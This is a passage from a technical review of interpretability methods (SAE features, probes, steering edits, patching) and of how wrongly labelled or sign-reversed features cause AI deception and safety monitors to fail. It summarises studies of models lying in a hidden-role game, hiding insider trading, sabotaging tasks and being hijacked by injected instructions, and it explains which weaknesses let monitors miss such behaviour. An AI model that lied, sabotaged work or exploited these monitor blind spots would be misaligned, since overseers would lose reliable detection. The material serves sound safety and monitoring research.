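Suppose h = (3, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (2.8, 1.5), and the feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2. Let the output be h₁ − 5h₂, which is −7 before any edit. Removing the feature from the reconstruction gives (0.8, 1.5) and an output of −6.7, so removal wrongly appears to raise the output by 0.3. The error-preserving edit subtracts the feature from h itself, which gives (1, 2) and an output of −9, a fall of 2.

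With a *null edit*, which leaves every feature as it is, the error-preserving formula returns h itself, but the plain reconstruction still changes the output by 2.3.

### Directions that separate and directions that translate

Steering with a probe can push the output the wrong way even when the probe has the correct sign. Schouten and Bloem distinguish two directions that people often treat as one. The *separating direction* n is perpendicular to the boundary between two classes, so for an activation h, n · h is positive on one side and negative on the other. The *translating direction* t is the direction an activation has to move to become the activation of the opposite statement. The two directions coincide if the network represents other features at right angles to t, but otherwise they can differ.

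Here is a sketch in two dimensions. Let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let c measure how familiar a statement sounds. Suppose that truth moves activations along (1, 0) and familiarity moves them along (1, 1), so that

h = τ(1, 0) + c(1, 1) = (τ + c, c).

The translating direction is t = (1, 0). The separating direction must be insensitive to familiarity, so it must be perpendicular to (1, 1), which gives n = (1, −1).

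| True? | Familiarity | Activation | Score along n | Score along t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| no | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| yes | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| no | −2 | (−3, −2) | −1 | −3 |

As a probe, n is perfect, while t has an AUROC of only 0.75. However, t is better for steering. Adding 2t to the second activation gives the first. Adding n gives (2, 1), which the probe classifies as true, but it also lowers familiarity from 2 to 1. If the model's tendency to answer "Yes" is τ + 3c, adding 2t raises it by 2, but adding n lowers it by 1.

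CCS searches for n, because its consistency loss is lowest when the two texts in a pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of a boundary. The differences within pairs lie along t, so their principal component does too. If steering with a CCS probe moves the answer the wrong way, a researcher should repeat the test along the pair differences before reversing the probe's sign.

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, but steering adds the feature's decoder direction, which is a separate vector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how poorly a decoder direction can indicate when its feature is active, using a small artificial network whose true features are known. The better of two SAEs had a decoder direction closely aligned with each of 22 true features, ignoring sign. For two of them, the matching SAE feature was never active in 500 samples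 that contained the true feature. Each of these two true features pointed in the opposite direction to another true feature, and the SAE had learned a single unit for each opposing pair. The SAE's ReLU passed only positive values, so the unit could be active for only one feature of the pair.

For one of these features, the SAE unit was already at zero, so ablating it had no effect and it was useless for monitoring the feature. Steering with a negative multiple still controlled the feature very well, moving the intended output 310 times as much as the other outputs on average.

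Bal's first version of the steering test ignored the sign of the match and pushed one unit the wrong way. The measured effect was zero because a ReLU at the network's output cut off the change. A feature steered the wrong way can therefore appear to do nothing, so it is worth steering in both directions. It is unclear how common such features are in real models. In a published SAE for GPT-2, Bal found acceptable matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was never active when its concept was present.

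### What observed activations can't determine

Testing interventions on every feature takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually steer or ablate only the features whose activity correlates with the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such correlations predict the effects of these interventions.

Let H be the activations at all token positions after the first, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit. The *first-order effect* of the edit, which they call its intervention attribution, is

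α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F lists how steeply the output changes with each number in the activation, and E is the average over prompts. Steering uses the same Δ for every prompt, while ablation uses a Δ that removes however much of the feature the prompt contains. Computing the gradient for a prompt takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training.

Observed activations and outputs alone often determine neither the size of α nor its sign. Take three prompts whose activations differ only in the first of two coordinates, and two possible functions for the rest of the network:

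| Activation | F(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ | G(x) = x₁ − 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 3: (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt 2 plus (0.6, 0.8): (1.6, 0.8) | 4.0 | −0.8 |

F and G agree on all the data, so every correlation, probe and difference in means computed from these prompts is the same for both. Yet steering along (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by 3 under F and lowers it by 1.8 under G. More prompts won't distinguish F from G unless they vary in the second coordinate.

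The general proof uses the same idea. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, and let ζ be a vector perpendicular to V. Adding ζ · (x − x₁) to the output function, where x₁ is any observed activation, doesn't change its values on the data. But it shifts the effect of the edit by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū is not in V, a suitable ζ can give this shift any value, positive or negative. Assuming that the function is smooth doesn't exclude this, because the added term is linear.

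With n prompts, V has at most n − 1 dimensions. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, which left at most eleven in a group, so V had at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside V. A larger and more varied sample would cover more directions, so the theorem is less restrictive for studies with many thousands of prompts. Anyone with access to the network's weights can also use the gradient to find the effect that the observations leave undetermined.

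### Why a probe can mispredict an edit

Probes can also fail when the edit stays inside the observed space. Guo and colleagues split the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the first-order effect into three parts.

*Curvature* can give a probe and a small edit opposite signs, because the probe fits a straight line across prompts while the edit follows the local slope. For example, the function F(x) = 2x − x³ passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so a probe fitted to these two points has a slope of 1, but the slope of F at both points is −1.

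*Correlated features* cause the second part. Suppose two coordinates are always equal, the output depends only on the second, and the edit changes only the first. The probe on the first coordinate predicts that an edit of 1 will change the output by 1, but the output stays the same.

The third part arises when the size of the edit varies with the slope, as in ablation. If activations are 0 and 2 with equal frequency and F(x) = x²/4, setting them all to zero has an average first-order effect of −1, while the probe predicts −0.5. The true average change is −0.5, so the probe is right in this example. The gradient gives the slope at the original activation, so the first-order estimate becomes less accurate for large edits.

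### How well gradients predicted real edits

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on four models, each with a published SAE at one layer, using tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and adding numbers. They ablated one feature at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer, in standard deviations:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
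|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The probe's sign scores are below chance, and reversing its predicted signs wouldn't fix them, because many of the errors could be predictions of no change. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

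A fairer comparison used probes that read the average over all positions, which removed almost all of these zero predictions. Their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 40%, 49%, 54% and 17% of cases for the four models, in the order of the table. For three of the four models, the probe was little or no better than chance at predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability. This is strong evidence against inferring the sign of a steering effect from a correlation, though only for these tasks and layers.

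In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks features by their statistical importance for the output put one feature first and another 23rd out of 39. Removing the top feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The 23rd feature had therefore been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient predicted both changes closely (0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, against actual values of 0.015 and 0.201). Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, and their selection rule required a case in which gradient-based selection did better, so it is only an illustration.

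Gradients predict an edit's effect less accurately as the edit gets larger. The effects of small steering edits matched the first-order prediction almost exactly. When the edit was as large as the feature's highest observed activity, the predicted sign was still right in nearly all cases, but at five times that size, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half. Removing ten features at once could reverse the sign. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradients predicted that removing either of two sets of ten features would raise the probability of "Italian", but both removals lowered it. Researchers can use gradients to choose which edits to try without much computation, but they should still run those edits at the strength they care about.

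### Effects through a path the network doesn't use

Even a large effect with the predicted sign may not reflect how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for *patching*, which copies part of an activation from one input into the processing of another.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer reads it. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. The output equals the second coordinate. Now patch from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0):

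| What the researcher copies | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| only the part along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| only the part along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying the whole activation doesn't change the output, so the property plays no role in it. Copying only the part along (1, 1) does change the output, because it turns the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. This effect is called a *patching illusion*. Its sign is also arbitrary, because the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) rank all normal inputs identically, but patching along them changes the output in opposite ways.

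In the real case, GPT-2 completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. A *logit* is the score a network gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Patching one direction inside one layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, lowered the difference by 46.7%. Patching the MLP's whole activation raised it by 8%.

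Comparing the effect of a direction with the effect of the whole activation is therefore a useful check, but not a decisive one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same location. Checking the size of the edit doesn't reveal an illusion, because the patched part is never longer than the full difference between the two activations. In the example above, the patched part has length 1.41 and the full difference has length 2.

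Wu and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such effects can still be meaningful. The effects are meaningful to someone who wants to control the output, since the edit does change it. But they aren't evidence that the network uses the direction on normal inputs, and their sign can't show what the direction means on those inputs.

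### Features the network can do without

A weak effect from an intervention does not show that the label is wrong, because removing one part of a network may change little if other parts do the same job.

Phi-4 is the exception among the five models that Agarwal and colleagues studied. They located its choice between plus and minus as precisely as in the other models, but subtracting the minus direction changed only 6 of 173 wrong minuses in determinant problems and 4 of 108 in calculus problems. They attribute this to about 15 layers that push toward the same symbol, and to the wrong symbol's large lead, a median of 17.8 logits in determinant problems. Redundancy among those layers can't be the whole explanation, because removing the contributions of the top 15 together lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. The failed edit doesn't show that the direction has the wrong label.

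*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 on the sentences about who receives the book. Munigety trained an SAE and found features that were active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on sentences with its name and had almost no effect on other sentences. Removing fifteen together left 98% of the answers correct, which Munigety takes as evidence of redundant pathways. I think this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top ten features belong to ten different names, so most of the fifteen were unrelated to the right answer for any given sentence.

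### When reversing the edit doesn't reverse the effect

A researcher who finds that adding a direction raises some output may expect that subtracting it will lower the output. This holds for very small edits, but larger ones also depend on curvature. To second order, the effects of adding and subtracting v are

F(h + v) − F(h) ≈ g + q and F(h − v) − F(h) ≈ −g + q,

where g = v · ∇F is the first-order effect and q = ½ vᵀ(∇²F)v is the curvature term. Reversing v changes the sign of g but not of q. If g is 1 and q is 3, adding v raises the output by 4 and subtracting it raises the output by 2.

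Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, found such an asymmetry in a network that generates protein sequences. A language model had labeled individual neurons with properties such as "high molecular weight". Amplifying the "high" neurons raised the weight of the generated proteins, and amplifying the "low" neurons lowered it. The researchers then multiplied the same neurons by a negative number. This reversed the effects on a measure of how strongly a protein repels water, but changed a measure of instability in no clear direction. Molecular weight rose whether they negated the "low" neurons or the "high" ones.

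The "high" label therefore predicted the effect of amplifying the neurons but not of negating them. Curvature could explain this, but the experiment can't confirm it because the negative edits weren't exactly equal and opposite to the positive ones, and the network generated each protein over many steps.

Running both edits separates the two terms. Half the difference between the two effects is an estimate of g, and half their sum is an estimate of q. If q is larger in magnitude than g, both edits move the output in the same direction, so the feature has no single steering sign at that strength.

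### How many labels survive an intervention

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often editing an SAE feature confirms its label. The researchers trained SAEs on two small Pythia models, at two layers each, and labeled every feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. They accepted a label if the token was more than four times as common as usual. They also applied this test to 16 *null controls*, which are features that should fail it, including random directions and scrambled features, and all 16 failed.

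This looks like a reliable test, but passing it didn't guarantee the expected effect. The researchers removed each of the most strongly labeled features and checked whether the model's predictions got worse for the labeled token in particular. With ΔL as the increase in prediction loss and SE as the standard error of the difference, the score was

S = (ΔL on the labeled token − ΔL elsewhere) / SE.

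A label counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss on the labeled token rose. Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% met both conditions, as did only 0.5% of comparison features that were similarly active but had other labels. The labels therefore carried information about what the features do, but more than half of them failed the test.

Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test. To check, the researchers used *positive controls*, directions built from the gradient so that they should affect the chosen token. On the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these controls, and 40% of the labels passed. On the larger model, removing the control directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test there.

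The researchers also activated features where they were normally inactive. This supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. About a quarter therefore passed only the activation test. Other parts of the network may compensate when such a feature is removed, or activating it may work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. The two tests alone can't distinguish these explanations.

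### Good detectors with weak effects

A feature can also remain a good detector while its effect on the output shrinks. Munigety rewrote the test sentences, replacing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" with the pattern "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed". All ten features tested as detectors kept an AUROC of 1.00, but the average effect of removing a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the name Sid, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

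The negative cases were sentences that didn't contain the name, so a feature that detected the name anywhere in the sentence would also have had a perfect AUROC. The result therefore supports the label "this name is present" more than "this name is the answer". Even so, it shows that a detection score can't reveal a loss of causal effect.

Munigety also found that the features that most sharply distinguished a name as the answer from the same name in the other role tended to have the smallest effects. The correlation was −0.56, but with only ten features, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time.

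### Which test supports which claim

"This feature means X" can express three different claims, and each needs its own test and its own evidence for the sign:

| Claim | Test | Evidence for the sign |
|---|---|---|
| *Reading*: the feature's activity indicates X | New labeled cases, including ones that resemble X | AUROC on those cases, with a fixed orientation |
| *Steering*: changing the feature changes an output | Error-preserving edits in both directions, compared with random directions of the same length | The change in the output at the strength someone will use |
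| *Mechanism*: the network uses the feature to produce that output | Ablation where the feature is naturally active, whole-activation patching, and tests of the later steps that should depend on it | Agreement between natural changes in the feature and the effects of editing it |

A safety monitor reads a feature to detect a property, so the feature doesn't need to control the model's behavior. A strong steering effect therefore can't replace a test on labeled cases. This test matters most for the sign. If a researcher chooses a probe's sign by steering with it, curvature, a correlated feature or an unused path could each lead to the wrong choice, and a few labeled examples would reveal the mistake. Even if a probe detects deception perfectly, subtracting its direction may not make the model more honest.

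## What a wrong label does to a safety monitor, and how to catch it

A safety monitor scores each new case and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Nobody knows the right answer for most of these cases, so a monitor that relies on a wrongly labeled feature can run for a long time before anyone notices. Its score may be reversed, so that harmful cases get the lowest values. The feature may not activate on the behavior it is named for, or it may respond to something else that often accompanies that behavior.

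### What the operator sees

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 episodes of an AI agent's work, and 10 of them are harmful. The scores of harmless episodes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful episodes have the same spread but a mean of 2.5. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, so 1% of harmless episodes exceed it.

A correct monitor raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,990). It catches a harmful episode with probability

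P(s > 2.33) = Φ(2.5 − 2.33) ≈ 0.57,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. It therefore catches about 6 of the 10 harmful episodes and raises about 106 alarms in total.

If the sign of every score is reversed, the harmless scores have the same distribution as before, so there are still about 100 false alarms. But the harmful scores now average −2.5, and the monitor catches none of them, because a score would have to be 4.8 standard deviations above that average to trigger an alarm.

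| Monitor | Alarms | Harmful episodes caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 106 | 5.7 | 0.96 |
| Reversed | 100 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Silent (scores harmful episodes like harmless ones) | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Correlated (fires when a text mentions deception) | 102 | 2 | 0.60 |

The last row assumes that 1% of the harmless episodes and 2 of the 10 harmful ones mention deception.

The number of alarms hardly differs between the four monitors. The count varies by about 10 from batch to batch by chance, so nobody would notice a difference of 6. Averaging over many batches wouldn't help much, because the operator doesn't know the number of harmful episodes or the exact false-positive rate. A true false-positive rate of 0.95% instead of 1% would lower the count by 5.

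Reading the alarms reveals more, but it can mislead. With the correct monitor, about one alarm in 19 is real. With the reversed monitor, no alarms are real, but the same would be true of a correct monitor watching a well-behaved agent. The correlated monitor may be the most convincing faulty monitor, because every alarm points to a passage about deception. AUROC on labeled cases would distinguish all four monitors.

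A reversal is easier to see if the harmless scores aren't centered on zero. Suppose they average −3 and the threshold is −0.67. Reversing the scores moves their average to +3, and nearly every episode triggers an alarm. But if the software recalibrates the threshold after the reversal, the false-positive rate returns to 1% and the fault is hidden again.

### Reversed scores in tests

No research paper seems to have documented a fully inverted monitor in live use. This is only weak evidence that none has existed, since the operator of such a monitor would have little reason to look for the fault. But researchers have found probes that are inverted on one kind of input.

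Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive chatbot answers. They then tested them on four kinds of lies from another dataset, Liars' Bench. These are the results for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, with activations from 20% and 66% of the way through its layers:

| Kind of lie | AUROC at 20% | AUROC at 66% | Lies caught at 20% | Lies caught at 66% |
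|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating a fact about itself, such as being an AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 91% | 99% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 8% | 10% |
| Choosing an answer it believes is wrong, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 96% | 76% |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1% | 0% |

Testing the probe only on the first kind of lie would give good reason to deploy it, but on the last kind it ranks lies as more honest than honest answers and catches almost none. The information needed to detect these lies was available, since a probe trained on them, reading activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.94 and 0.95. The failure isn't specific to Mistral, since the original Liars' Bench study reported an AUROC of 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

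Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The data also fit another explanation, that the probe may track some other property, such as a cautious tone, that accompanies honesty in the training data and lying in the test data. In either case, reversing the probe would fix the results in the last row but ruin those in the first, as with directions that reverse on negated sentences.

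A reporting rule can hide an inversion. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) counts a detector's transfer to a new benchmark as "near chance" if its AUROC is below 0.60, and acknowledges that this includes results whose whole confidence interval lies below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.13 would therefore get the same description as one of 0.50, although only the first indicates a wrong sign.

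Inversions also occur in detectors of AI-written text. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) examines features that point toward machine authorship in general text and away from it in personalized text. It measures how much each of seven detectors relied on such features, using test sets without the usual signals of meaning and topic. Six relied on them in the ordinary direction and got worse on personalized text. The seventh, based on entropy, relied on them in the opposite direction and improved. A test like this can therefore predict a reversal before anyone deploys the detector.

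### A sign error in training

The best-known sign error of this kind happened in training, so it is only an analogy for monitoring. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a language model learned to write text that people would rate as positive and happy. Training maximized a reward of the form

R = r − βK,

where r is the predicted human rating and K measures how far the model has drifted from ordinary language. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would have rewarded drift and probably produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training in effect maximized −r − βK. The model kept writing fluent text while aiming for the lowest possible rating.

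The instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop the process, just as any Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

The raters could at least see that something was wrong. A reversed monitor produces no offensive text, only an ordinary number of false alarms.

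Training data can cause a reversal even when the code works as intended. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied a reward model, a network that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Further training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed the reward model's preferences in seven other domains.

### Features that stay silent

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of "deception" labels on a lying model. It adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties. The model reads an invented transcript of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the secret leader of the Fascist side. It wins if the others elect it president. Two players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

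All 38 models they tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined SAE features in Gemma 2 whose automatic labels mentioned deception. These four stayed inactive in most of the lies:

- "deception and betrayal" (feature 14971)
- "falsehoods in political speech" (1741)
- "deception and manipulation" (6442)
- "misinformation in news contexts" (10248)

Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The four features were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study, in which a simulated stock trader hid its use of inside information.

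In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues tried steering Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game that used snails and slugs to avoid political associations. They adjusted more than 100 features, mostly related to deception, dishonesty and identity. The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the slug leader, whether they turned the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up. The tool did work on simpler concepts. For example, turning down a banana feature stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

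There were exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but also made the text barely coherent. Turning the feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" up to its maximum made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly, so at least one label did predict an effect on lying.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and call their findings preliminary. They say the features were dormant in "most" examples but give no rate. An appendix lists two of the four features as "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search that found them. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies were closer to role-play than to spontaneous deception. The failed steering is also weak evidence about how well the features detect lies.

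Still, the result is what one would expect if the labels describe text about deception rather than the act of deceiving.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report better results without labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered an opportunity for insider trading, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither. When they plotted the SAE activations in two dimensions, the responses in which the model made the trade formed a separate cluster from the refusals. This held with SAEs for both an 8B and a 70B model.

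This doesn't show that the activations separate lies from honest answers, because a model that makes an illegal trade isn't necessarily lying about it, and one that refuses may be writing a different kind of text. The features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so a monitor built on these clusters would probably detect trading rather than lying.

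### Using labels only to choose the inputs

Labels can be useful even if many of them are wrong, as long as another method determines how to use the features. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a lie detector this way on Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". They then trained a logistic regression on each feature's highest, lowest and average activation over a response, using DolusChat responses known to be truthful or deceptive.

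The detector reached an AUROC of 0.903, but this need not contradict the results from *The Secret Agenda*, because logistic regression learns the weight of every feature from the labeled examples. A feature that is more active on honest answers gets a negative weight, and one that carries no information gets a weight near zero, whatever its label. The feature labels only determined which features the regression could use. Measuring how much they contributed would require comparing the detector with one built on 1,598 randomly chosen features.

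A logistic regression on raw activations from one middle layer worked better, reaching 0.993 on the same data. Raw activations also did clearly better with only 300 labeled examples, although Cundy and Gleave had expected the preselected features to help most when labeled examples were scarce.

The comparison by Moustafa and colleagues is closer to what a monitor would face, because they tested on kinds of lies that the probe hadn't seen in training. They used Gemma-2-27B and all 131,072 features of an SAE at one layer, without selecting any by label. The last two columns show how well a probe trained on each kind of lie could do:

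| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Raw, trained on this kind | SAE, trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating a fact about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

SAE features worked about as well as raw activations and had the same weaknesses, including the reversed ranking in the last row. The differences are small and the researchers didn't test their significance, so we can't conclude much from them. But the table gives no evidence that splitting activations into nameable features makes a detector generalize better to new kinds of lies.

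*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found a similar gap. Its deception probes scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three kinds of deception they weren't trained on, while probes trained on those kinds scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. The activations contained the information needed to detect each kind, but the direction learned on the original data didn't capture it well.

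### Features that follow something else

A monitor can also fire on a cue that happened to accompany the behavior in the test data. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few of the words associated with each feature into text without reasoning was enough to activate 45–90% of the features, across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets.

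The cue can be as simple as length. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), an audit of probes for harmful requests, found a test scenario in which prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995, so a probe could do very well there without representing harm. The audit also replaced words with synonyms, which lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on particular words, but they could still depend on length, because synonyms hardly change the length of the text.

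An operator can test for this fault with matched pairs of examples that differ in the behavior but share the suspected cue. For a deception monitor, one pair could be a false report of a test result and a truthful report of the same length.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

Even a monitor with the right label and sign can be useless at a threshold that keeps false alarms to a level the operator can handle. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on unfamiliar data. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught only 2–8% of deceptive cases. In the example with 10 harmful episodes, such a monitor would usually catch none, like the reversed one.

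Other probes do much better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested falsehood probes on AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did. The gap was largest for the agent Qwen3.5-397B, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out what someone has to specify before a probe's score supports a claim about alarms:

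- *Target*: the property or event that the alarm is supposed to indicate.
- *Observability*: the information that a detector without access to activations could use at the same moment.
- *Identity*: which cases count as the same, so that none appears in both training and test data.
- *Timing*: when the monitor reads the score, for example before or after the agent acts.
- *Unit*: what counts as one case, such as a step, a task or a whole conversation.
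- *Comparator*: the ordinary text-based detector that the probe has to beat.
- *Calibration*: the separate data and the rule that fix the threshold.
- *Cost*: the computing time, the reviewers' work and the harm from wrongly stopping an agent.

A monitor's false-positive rate can depend heavily on whether it is measured per step or per task. If the rate is 5% per step and each task has ten independent steps, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

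Calibration requires a minimum amount of data. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among m independent harmless cases as the threshold. More than a share α of all harmless cases can exceed it only if every one of the m cases came from the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the operator needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 harmless cases, and for the 1% threshold in the example above it is 299. With fewer cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold and abstains.

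Gao tested monitors against these requirements on four tasks, and none met them all. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, one monitor ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold meant to keep false positives at 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack had succeeded at least once in ten attempts. For the two main monitors that used activations, thresholds meant for 10% false positives produced 19–20% in the test, which suggests that the calibration cases didn't resemble the test cases closely enough.

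The rule for setting the threshold uses only harmless cases, so a reversed monitor would pass it. Gao also required a commitment, made before the test, that each monitor would detect at least 80% of harmful cases at the chosen threshold. This requirement would catch the reversal. Gao doesn't present 80% as a universal standard, and the correct monitor in the example above would also fail it. But some minimum detection rate is essential, because the false-positive rate can't show whether a monitor's sign is reversed.

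### Testing the running monitor

The simplest check is to feed known harmful cases through the live system. If a correct monitor catches 57% of them, the chance that it misses five in a row is 0.43⁵, or about 1.5%, so five straight misses are a good reason to stop and investigate. The cases have to pass through the same software as real ones, because the fault may lie outside the probe. For example, an offline test of the probe wouldn't reveal a bug in the alarm code that makes it check for scores *below* the threshold instead of above it.

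An operator can learn more from the raw scores than from the alarms, especially when the monitor is weak. For example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 and bell-shaped scores catches only about 6% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, so it would miss five in a row 75% of the time even if it worked as intended. But the average score of those five cases would fall below the harmless average only about 5% of the time if the sign were correct, compared with about 95% if it were reversed.

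The test cases should include several kinds of the behavior, since a monitor can pass on one kind and be inverted on another. They should also include harmless cases in the same format, since a monitor that detects only the style of the tests could otherwise pass.

### Storing the orientation

Studies differ on what a high probe output means. For Burns and colleagues, it means that a statement is true, while for Cundy and Gleave it means deception. An engineer who replaces one kind of probe with the other can reverse a monitor's output even if the new probe works as designed.

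The file that contains the probe should therefore also state what a high score means and record the model version, layer, token position, prompt format, SAE version, normalization and threshold. If the file includes a few reference texts with their expected scores, the software can test this information by scoring the texts every time it starts, and stop if the results have changed.

Normalization is easy to overlook. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on new kinds of lies under two conditions. One rescales the activations with averages from the training data, and the other uses averages from the whole test set. Only the first matches deployment, where an auditor doesn't have the full set of future cases.

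### Re-anchoring after a change

A change to the model can make a stored direction out of date. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models for four properties, including harmful requests and private information. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes.

The drop in AUROC depended mainly on the kind of update. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8–3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43–54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70. Large drops also varied by type of monitor, from 8% of tests for a probe that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them to 57% for private information.

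A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in the share of cases a monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate. For a monitor of high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

In most cases the information was still there, but the direction had moved. Duan repaired the probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and the updated model. If h(x) is the old activation and h′(x) the new one, the method learns a matrix A that makes A h′(x) resemble h(x). The old probe then reads the converted activation,

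s(x) = v · A h′(x).

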